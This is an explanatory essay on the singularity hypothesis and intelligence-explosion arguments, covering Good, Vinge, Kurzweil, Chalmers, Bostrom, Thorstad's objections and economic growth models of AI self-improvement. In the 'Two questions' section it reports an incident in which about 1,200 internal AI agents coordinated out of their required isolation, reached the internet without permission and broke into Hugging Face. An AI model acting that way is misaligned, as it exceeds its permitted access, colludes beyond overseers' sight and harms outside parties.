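# The Singularity Hypothesis and How to Judge Whether It Is a Genuine Threat

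## What the hypothesis says and where it came from

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI will undergo an intelligence explosion and quickly become far more intelligent than humans. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. This would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. The end point would be superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

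The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. For decades, mostly mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers discussed it. Now the heads of AI companies discuss it loosely in public. In July 2026 ABC News ran the headline *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*. In December Altman, whose company makes ChatGPT, said on a podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the word has no agreed measurable threshold. Without one, nobody can tell which of the two statements was wrong.

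### Good's argument of 1965

The classic statement of the hypothesis is one paragraph in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper about memory, meaning and artificial neurons. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

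Much of Good's argument holds up. If people built the first such machine, then that machine, as a better designer than people, should be able to design a better one. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, which is a better designer still. This gives a series of machines, each better than the last. But "explosion" implies speed, and Good gives no premise about how much better each machine is or how long it takes to build.

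The missing premise is that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. Each improvement produces a better designer, but the remaining improvements get harder to find because earlier designers took the easy ones. Suppose the first doubling of machine ability takes a year. If each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, the tenth arrives after more than a thousand years. If every doubling takes a year, ability grows at a steady rate, about a thousandfold in a decade. If each takes half as long as the last, any number of doublings fits inside two years. Good's stated premises are true in all three cases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) singles out his word "unquestionably" because an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some scarce input limits the process. After Good, the philosopher David Chalmers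 reconstructed the argument with its premises made explicit.

Before Good, the mathematician John von Neumann had made a more cautious claim in a 1949 lecture on machines that build machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of forerunners, includes the lecture. Von Neumann thought that a machine below a critical level of complexity can only build machines simpler than itself. Above that level, the process can become explosive "if properly arranged".

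Good's paragraph also begins with the ultraintelligent machine already built. Much of the rest of the paper is about how to build one. Good expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network that would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement. He addresses the step from human-level ability to ultraintelligence with a guess about cost, made in reply to the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a man when the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that double the money would buy ultraintelligence. He gave no argument for the figure. He also thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century, but it was not.

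Good wrote that the machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but many quotations of the passage omit this condition. He was sure the explosion would happen but unsure whether it would be good or bad. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Two pages later, he estimates its value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but adds that "the sign is uncertain" and mentions that the human race might become redundant.

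### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" came into the subject from von Neumann. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technological change, which seemed to von Neumann to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann appears to have had ordinary technological progress in mind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, later applied the word to Good's machine.

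In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) described the singularity as a limit on forecasting, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". According to Vinge, science-fiction writers noticed this limit first, because their careful extrapolations kept leading to a future with minds they could not imagine. He listed several possible routes to the singularity: self-improving AI, computer networks that "wake up", people joined very closely to their computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

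Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, hardware would stop improving, and we would have very powerful computers but no runaway improvement. In that case, the premise missing from Good's argument would be false.

*The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a period when technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". AI is only part of this change. Kurzweil attributes it to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, a tendency of all technology, and of biological evolution before it, to speed up. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year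 2000. He expects humans and machines eventually to merge, leaving no distinction between them.

Kurzweil has mostly kept to his dates. In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he recalled predicting in 1999 that a computer would be able to do anything a human can by 2029. In Penguin's summary of the book, AI becomes superintelligent during the 2030s and people connect their brains to it by 2045. Publishers Weekly's review quotes Kurzweil on "layers of virtual neurons" in the cloud. Only this connection between brains and AI is the singularity in his sense. Vinge's singularity would have come a decade earlier, with the first superhuman machine.

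The two also differ over pace. Vinge thought the change might happen almost instantly. His later *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* distinguished hard takeoffs from soft ones, which take years and may have no clear beginning or end, and he classed the one in Kurzweil's book as soft. Doubts about one version may therefore not apply to another. The economist John Quiggin's old review of Kurzweil's book, reprinted as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), describes an almost instantaneous change in what it means to be human, produced by AI and biotechnology together. A reader can find re-engineered bodies far-fetched and still think that AI research may soon speed itself up.

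Mathematicians used the word first. In their sense, a growth curve has a singularity if the quantity goes to infinity at a finite date. One example is the case above in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, where the quantity goes to infinity at two years. Kurzweil's version does not meet this definition, since he writes that growth rates will stay finite and only look vertical. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. He reads a singularity in a model as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before that date. Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential curve without having a singularity.

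### How people build an AI system, and where AI comes in

At AI companies today, "AI improves AI" looks more like a firm using its current product to develop the next one than like a program rewriting its own code.

A system such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is built around a neural network, a vast collection of numbers that a computer combines with an input text to produce an output. To set these numbers, the developer shows the network enormous amounts of text, has it repeatedly guess the next fragment, and adjusts the numbers after the guesses to make the right fragment more likely. This produces a base model, which can continue any text but is not yet a good assistant. The developer then trains it further, in a stage called post-training. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the kind of post-training behind many recent gains in coding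 and mathematics, in which the model tries problems whose answers a program can check, and the developer trains it to produce more of the sort of text that led to right answers.

The quality of the result depends on computing, data and algorithms. Computing means the chips and how long the developer runs them, which can be three months or more for one training run. Data includes text from the internet, demonstrations by experts and, increasingly, problems and solutions that AI systems have generated. Algorithms are the design of the network, the procedure for adjusting the numbers and the method for post-training. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips, which researchers call software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

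Researchers improve algorithms by thinking of a change, writing the code, testing it in small experiments, and putting what works into the next large training run. AI can now do parts of each step, and it can also produce training data and help design chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) separates hardware improvements from software improvements because they happen at such different speeds. Manufacturing often delays a better chip for years, whereas a better model can start doing research almost as soon as it exists. Most of the current debate is therefore about a software-driven explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and methods with a roughly fixed stock of chips.

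Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and compares a closed loop to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where the sound goes round until it is only noise. That is a fair objection to a system that learns only from its own output. AI research is not quite closed in that way, since experiments provide outside evidence, such as whether an altered model trains faster. It is harder to answer Salvaggio's narrower point that this kind of post-training works where a program can grade the answer, which it cannot do for the choice of a research question.

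### Four claims under one name

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several things. Ord applies it to everything from humans doing nearly all the research to AI doing all of it, whether the gains explode or fizzle out. Others reserve it for full automation. The term covers four claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that AI helps with AI research. This is already true. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. But this alone is little evidence of an explosion, because computer chips have helped engineers design better chips for decades without anyone calling that an explosion.

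A bolder claim is that AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues define this ability as making technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, without human help and at the same cost. A company with such AI might still keep its researchers because of regulation or because organisations change slowly. Full automation has not happened yet, but Chan and colleagues think the possibility of it happening within a few years deserves to be taken seriously.

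The next claim is that progress then accelerates by itself, meaning that it keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the stock of chips and every other outside input stay fixed. Full automation does not guarantee this. Even in a laboratory that runs entirely on AI, each doubling can take longer than the last. Progress can also hit a bottleneck, an input or step that limits the pace however much the rest improves, such as too few chips for experiments or a training run that takes months. Full automation is not strictly necessary either. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, humans still do part of the work, and progress accelerates if AI's contribution grows strongly enough with its abilities.

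The last claim is that the result is superintelligence. Acceleration could stop at some ceiling short of that. It could also stay narrow, with AI becoming superb at tuning AI systems but not much better at anything else, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues include in their models. Ord notes that many recent models track efficiency, so strictly they predict a "labour explosion", a rapid growth in the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do. Vinge raised this problem in 1993, when he asked whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. A million tireless researchers of ordinary talent would change the world, but they would not obviously amount to a superintelligence. Superintelligence might also come without any explosion, after a long period of steady progress.

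### What counts as an explosion

Specialists define "intelligence explosion" differently, even in two papers from the same month, September 2026. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues say it occurs "when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time".

Suppose the pace of AI progress rises tenfold, stays there for two years, and then falls back because chips run short. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, so the two years would contain twenty years' worth. This would be a large intelligence explosion under the Chan definition but not under the Cunningham definition, because nothing went to infinity. It could still count as a self-sustaining acceleration that came to an end. Growth can also follow a curve with a singularity without meeting the Chan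 definition. Ord mentions work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population rose roughly in proportion to its size, and who described this with equations that have a singularity at a finite date. Almost nobody who lived during that growth saw years of progress happen in months.

So rejecting infinite capability as physically absurd does not refute the Chan claim. Cunningham and colleagues themselves focus mostly on the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration, which doesn't require infinite capability. The Chan definition is also more useful for assessing danger, because a legislature or safety team that works over months and years would be in trouble if progress were ten times faster than it is now, whatever happened to the pace afterwards.

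### Two questions

The likelihood of an intelligence explosion depends on how fast research ideas get harder to find, how much computing the experiments need, and which tasks resist automation. Whether AI is a serious threat depends on what capable systems do, who controls them, and how well institutions cope. Evidence about one question is only partly relevant to the other, and an explosion could be likely or unlikely whether or not AI is a serious threat.

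Someone who expects an intelligence explosion may fear it because it would leave too little time to notice and correct mistakes. Someone else may expect one and not fear it much, either because machines might meet Good's condition of being docile enough to help people control them, or because new inventions might still have to wait for laboratories, factories and regulators, which would give society time to adjust.

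It is equally consistent to doubt the explosion and fear AI. In 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal AI agents were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened without an explosion, and Chan and colleagues, who recount the incident, judge that the gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level an explosion requires. If an explosion is unlikely, that is a reason to dismiss only the dangers that depend on speed.

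The remaining combination is to expect neither an intelligence explosion nor a serious threat. Defending it requires arguing that improvements will get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them, and that people can manage whatever capabilities AI reaches at that slower pace.

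## Testing the philosophical argument for an explosion

Good never said how hard each improvement would be for the machine making it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into a numbered argument and stated this missing premise, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. Very little evidence supports the premise, but several of the best-known objections also prove less than they seem to.

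### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI+ will follow soon after AI.
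3. Absent defeaters, AI++ will follow soon after AI+.

Chalmers concludes that superintelligence is coming unless defeaters prevent it. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He chose these long periods to be conservative, and they allow for a transition that takes a working lifetime.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban or a simple lack of interest. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the argument almost trivial. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or the AI+ systems themselves may decide not to build a successor. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that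 the US government would probably not try to prevent AI+, since a foreign power might then build it first.

Chalmers gives two arguments for step 1. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, that is, simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the second argument. Intelligence may have evolved on almost no planets, and anyone who asks how easily it evolves must live on a planet where it did, so its evolution on Earth doesn't show that it evolves easily. Chalmers therefore gave that argument a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries.

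Step 2 depends on how people first reach human-level AI. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Copying a brain more exactly would not make the copy cleverer than the original. Machine learning is different because developers can usually improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

In 2010 Chalmers gave human-level AI better than even odds before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He criticizes step 3, which covers what happens after that.

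### The proportionality thesis

Step 3 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that whenever a designer becomes more intelligent, its ability to design intelligent systems grows in the same proportion. Suppose the best machine that people can build is 10% more intelligent than they are. By the thesis, that machine can build something 10% more intelligent than the best that people can build. Since the machine is itself the best that people can build, its successor is 10% more intelligent than it is, and the same reasoning applies to the successor.

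The table starts with humans at 100 and follows three possible series of machines. The thesis holds only in the first.

| Generation | 10% gain every time | Each gain half the last (10%, 5%, 2.5%, ...) | 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, ...) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 | 124.8 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 133.0 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 | 155.6 |

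If each generation gains a steady 10%, intelligence passes a hundred times the human level at generation 49. If each gain is half the last, the total never reaches 122. Chalmers uses this halving pattern to illustrate diminishing returns, which he considers perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the argument. In the last column, intelligence grows without limit but takes more than 600 generations to double. So a sceptic can reject the thesis without believing that intelligence has an upper limit.

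The thesis also leaves out how long each generation takes. If each takes a year, a steady 10% gain needs about half a century to reach the hundredfold level, which is impressive but too slow to call an explosion. Chalmers gets the speed from a separate premise, that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain. He describes a "speed explosion", in which machines that design processors work faster each time the processors improve. If every two years of subjective work doubled their speed and added 10% to their intelligence, infinitely many generations would in theory fit into four calendar years. Chalmers adds that even if the gains in intelligence shrink, a modest gain combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

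Drew McDermott, an AI researcher and one of the commentators, objected that a series of ever smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument stipulates a minimum increase per generation. This is logically correct, but the argument then depends entirely on the claim that every generation can achieve that minimum. The claim doesn't have to hold forever, since a hundred or so generations could be enough. It still needs evidence, and Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on it.

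His own evidence is one comparison between Alan Turing and an average human. Turing was a somewhat better designer, and he designed a computer, while the average human designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers.

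Chalmers has an answer to the slide, because his argument also works with a narrower ability in place of intelligence. If better programmers can build programs that are better programmers still, programming ability will explode, and other abilities will follow to the extent that they are correlated with it. But that correlation is open to doubt, since a superb programmer may be no good at medicine or diplomacy. The Turing example also no longer helps, because there is no sign that Turing's machines could design anything. Thorstad is right that this example is not evidence for the proportionality thesis, though the thesis may be true over some range.

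### Intelligence and its surroundings

If people cleverer than Turing built nothing, design ability must depend on more than intelligence. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, took this idea much further in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body and environment, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from their civilisation, including language, books, tools and other people. No single human brain has designed an intelligence greater than itself, so Chollet concluded that a machine with a slightly better brain would not be able to either.

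Some of Chalmers's commentators had similar worries about bodies and culture. Chalmers replied that if these are essential, people can supply them, by putting an AI in a robot body among other intelligent systems or by simulating its surroundings along with its brain. For AI research, this reply is stronger now than when he made it, because an AI system that helps build its successor works inside a company that has chips, experimental results, human colleagues and many other AI systems. Chollet's argument works well against the idea of a lone program thinking its way to superintelligence, but much less well against the idea of a whole laboratory getting faster.

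Chollet also pointed out that science as a whole already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet by his account it has advanced at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists and their funding grew exponentially. His point does apply to laboratories, but the main difference is that a more efficient AI system immediately gives a company more AI researchers on the same chips. A discovery in physics does not produce more physicists, who take decades to raise and educate.

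### Who has to prove what

Thorstad begins his own case by placing the burden of proof on advocates of the singularity hypothesis. He defines the hypothesis as the claim that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He considers this claim extraordinary, meaning that it starts with a low probability, so its advocates must give many excellent reasons for it. Accelerating growth is not enough by itself, because it often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

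One reply is that acceleration is not so extraordinary, because it would roughly continue a past pattern. David Roodman's 2020 study of long-run economic growth suggests that the growth rate of the world economy has itself risen over thousands of years, in a pattern close to the kind that reaches infinity at a finite date. But the record can also be read as a few jumps from slower to faster growth, and the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for a long time. The population forecast also came from this sort of curve. Roodman's work is a reason to give some large future acceleration more than a tiny probability, but it is a poor guide to whether machines will soon become vastly more intelligent, or whether the change would take months.

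Another mistake is to treat a hard achievement as an improbable one. In *No nonsense*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2013) replied to David Sumpter, who had compared an intelligence explosion with far easier feats, such as keeping a walking robot upright in a gust of wind. Häggström, who is agnostic about the explosion, used his own running as a counterexample. Finishing a half marathon is many times harder than finishing its first 500 metres, but he put his chances at about 0.97 for the full distance and 0.995 for the first 500 metres. The probability of an explosion is very difficult to estimate, but this does not make it small or large, and Thorstad can fairly ask for positive evidence.

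Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the working paper, but the published abstract calls them "undersupported". The published paper still says elsewhere that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. "Undersupported" fits his arguments better, because they mostly show that advocates have not made their case, rather than that the hypothesis is false.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

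The most important objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy ones go first, and the wait between catches gets longer. US regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but crop yield growth fell by 15%. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort as at the start.

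Thorstad points out that good ideas become harder to find as the easier ones are used up, so AI researchers would face the same problem even if they were cleverer than human ones.

But the number of fishermen may grow too. Suppose a new algorithm doubles the number of AI researchers that a company can run on its chips, and the next doubling takes one and a half times as much work. Twice as many researchers do that work in three-quarters of the time. If this continues, each doubling takes more work than the last but less time. If the work triples each time instead, twice as many researchers need one and a half times as long, and progress slows down even though AI does all of it. So diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion, even if the AI researchers never get any smarter. An explosion depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, which only measurements can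 show.

The example assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. A thousand copies of one system share its blind spots and may all try the same idea. But each copy is as good as the original, whereas a company that keeps hiring humans will eventually have to hire less talented ones. Real laboratories might be on either side of the threshold.

Thorstad knows that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns, but he replies that even a slight fall in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. He accepts that such a fall may not seriously threaten research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. This is a big concession because several years of progress at today's pace might be such a jump, although the distance from a mouse to a human certainly is not.

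### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Even if ideas keep coming, one slow step can limit the whole process. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit but the remaining tenth can't speed up at all. The whole process can then become at most ten times faster. In AI, the slow step might be mining materials, building chip factories or generating electricity. Software improvements might also run out, since people have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time.

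The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support Thorstad's conclusion that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. In his own example, progress still runs at ten times its former speed, which meets Chan and colleagues' definition of an explosion. A bottleneck like this rules out infinite growth and a takeoff in hours. To rule out years of progress in months, it would have to make up much more of the process. For example, if half the work could not go any faster, the speed of progress could at most double.

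Bottlenecks can be overcome. A company that runs short of data can look for algorithms that learn from less, or use more computing to generate data. How well this works also needs to be measured. The training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which suggests that software had plenty of room to improve, at least recently.

Thorstad's examples of physical limits come mostly from chips. The best transistors were about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if too much energy goes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to doubt that hardware can keep doubling at its old rate. They apply less to a software-driven explosion, although AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments.

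Everyone in this debate agrees that growth has a limit, but they disagree about where it is. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had reached the upper limit of intelligence with humans. That seems right, but growth could still stop before it reaches the limits set by physics. Ord lists several lower limits, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do, and training data that lacks knowledge people have never written down. An explosion could stall at any of these, perhaps well short of AI++, or only after a great deal of progress.

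### The problem of measuring intelligence

All these arguments refer to growth in intelligence, so they need a way to measure it. Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible. He also cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially over time while performance improved only linearly.

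The straight line in chess and Go, however, comes from the choice of scale. Researchers rate players by Elo score, which Ord points out is a logarithmic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and every 400 Elo points multiply these odds by ten. If a program gains 400 points per decade, it is correct to say that its Elo score grows linearly and also that its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade.

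Even so, not all of the Thompson results support the case for an explosion. People who use weather forecasts care about accuracy itself, so a scale that makes small improvements look exponential is of no use to them. The choice of scale is also a problem for Chalmers, who admits that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. "Ten per cent more intelligent" means nothing until someone says what the numbers stand for. Chalmers asks for a measure that fits our intuitions, but we can't tell by intuition whether a chess program has improved steadily or exponentially.

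In 2019, Chollet proposed a different kind of measure. As Ord describes it, intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, so we should measure capability per unit of input, such as data or computing. On that view, a system that knew everything but needed enormous amounts of training for each new task would not be very intelligent.

Some claims still hold when the scale changes. If a quantity goes to infinity at a certain date, its logarithm does too, so Ord can ask whether growth is singular without first choosing between the quantity and its logarithm. This doesn't work when one of the scales has a maximum. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes can go to infinity while its accuracy only reaches 100%, and a system can do clerical work without mistakes and not be superintelligent.

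We can avoid the question of how intelligent AI systems are by measuring something the feedback loop uses, such as how much useful research a company's AI systems do in a day. This is roughly what the economic models are meant to do. But such a measure cannot show whether the systems have become vastly more intelligent than people or only more numerous.

### Bostrom's optimisation power and recalcitrance

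Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the other leading philosophical argument for an explosion, which has the same difficulty over scale. As Thorstad presents the argument, the rate at which intelligence improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence.

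Let *I* be the machine's intelligence, and suppose its design effort grows in proportion to *I*. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom instead lets recalcitrance fall as 1/*I*, so that doubling the machine's intelligence halves the difficulty of each further unit. The rate of improvement is effort divided by recalcitrance, so it is now proportional to *I*², and *I* becomes infinite at a finite date. If outside designers add a constant effort, equal at the start to the machine's own, *I* doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times larger after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

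Bostrom derives falling recalcitrance from the history of computing. He supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says is about in line with past improvement in hardware and software. Each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the one before, so the effort needed to add each unit keeps falling.

Thorstad rejects both parts of this. The effort was not constant, since a doubling of hardware came to need eighteen times as much research as it once had. Intelligence did not double along with the hardware, either. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, so Bostrom's equation would not even give exponential growth.

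The eighteenfold increase weakens Bostrom's argument less than it appears to, because it is an increase in effort per doubling, whereas Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors rose more than a millionfold, so a late doubling took eighteen times the effort of an early one but added about a million times as many transistors. The effort per transistor therefore fell enormously. If intelligence and design ability had grown in step with the number of transistors, Bostrom's equation would still give faster-than-exponential growth. Thorstad's rebuttal therefore depends on his claim that they did not, which is plausible but may or may not hold depending on how they are measured. Bostrom's argument needs the opposite claim, but he gives no measure by which it is true.

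Bostrom also gives five more concrete reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Three are improvements that could easily happen: streamlining the first brain emulation, training a system on far more text (such as the whole Library of Congress), and giving a system more and faster hardware. Thorstad accepts that these would help but sees no reason why they should lead to superintelligence. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has helped us only to a limited extent. Developers have since trained AI on vast amounts of text with very impressive results, but those results came over several years and many models. Bostrom's other two reasons are that one clever software insight might be enough, or that a system might cross a threshold of general reasoning ability and then rapidly improve itself. Thorstad replies that these are possibilities without evidence, which seems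 fair for 2014.

### The hypothesis that survives

Thorstad argues against a very strong hypothesis that people have actually held. Bostrom thought it highly likely that the takeoff would last between minutes and a few years. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set their minimum target at a hundred to a thousand times human intelligence. Thorstad's objections work well together against claims this strong, because growth has to continue past every bottleneck and ceiling over a huge range, on a scale that nobody has defined.

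*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a response to the recent philosophical criticism, accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but argues that self-improvement could credibly change the abilities of AI models within a short time, by enough to matter for safety. This weaker claim doesn't require infinite growth or a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. A few years of rapid progress would be enough, even if progress then reached a limit.

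Physical limits and doubts about whether acceleration could continue over many orders of magnitude do little to undermine the weaker claim. It still needs evidence, but a less extraordinary amount. It would be false if research got harder faster than the AI workforce grew, so that AI's help faded before progress had sped up much. It would also be false if slow steps, such as experiments that need scarce chips, took up so much of the research process that even unlimited AI labour could speed it up only slightly.

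## Choosing a mathematical model of self-improvement

Whether AI research speeds itself up depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the research gets harder. Many recent forecasts of an intelligence explosion model this with some version of an equation from economics. In the equation's usual form, growth that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity at a finite date. In August 2026 Ord showed that this result comes largely from the form of the equation, and that growth in a more realistic model can accelerate enormously without a singularity.

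### A power law for growth

Let *A* be software efficiency, the amount of AI capability that a given amount of computing yields. In the simplest model of feedback, the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the rate at which *A* rises. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent *p* sets how strongly past progress affects further progress. (Ord writes *r* for this exponent, but most other papers use *r* for a different quantity.)

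If *p* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed of improvement, so *A* grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If *p* is below 1, doubling *A* less than doubles the speed, so percentage growth falls, though *A* keeps rising. If *p* is above 1, percentage growth rises with *A*, and *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. In the table, *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year, so all four curves start equally steep.

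| Growth exponent p | Year 1 | Year 1.9 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.9 | 6 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 12 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | infinite at year 2 | – |

The last row is so different because of how its doubling times change. Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, which is about 1.4 times as long when *p* is 0.5 and half as long when *p* is 2. Whenever *p* is above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so their sum is finite and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

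### From Jones's equation to the standard model

The power law does not explain where *p* comes from. Most recent models take it from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here *L* is research labour and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. Lambda (λ) accounts for researchers repeating each other's work and having to coordinate. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. Beta (β) is how fast ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed research staff could improve *A* by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same staff add the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of *A*.

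With a fixed staff, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so the growth rate of *A* falls. Jones attributed the steady growth of the past to a growing population. For *A* to grow steadily, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research labour supports λ/β doublings of *A*. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research effort. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, *r* is 2, and a research staff that doubles every ten years can double *A* every five.

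Full automation changes the equation because *A* now helps to produce *L*. If AI does all the research and software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is then computing multiplied by software efficiency, or L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

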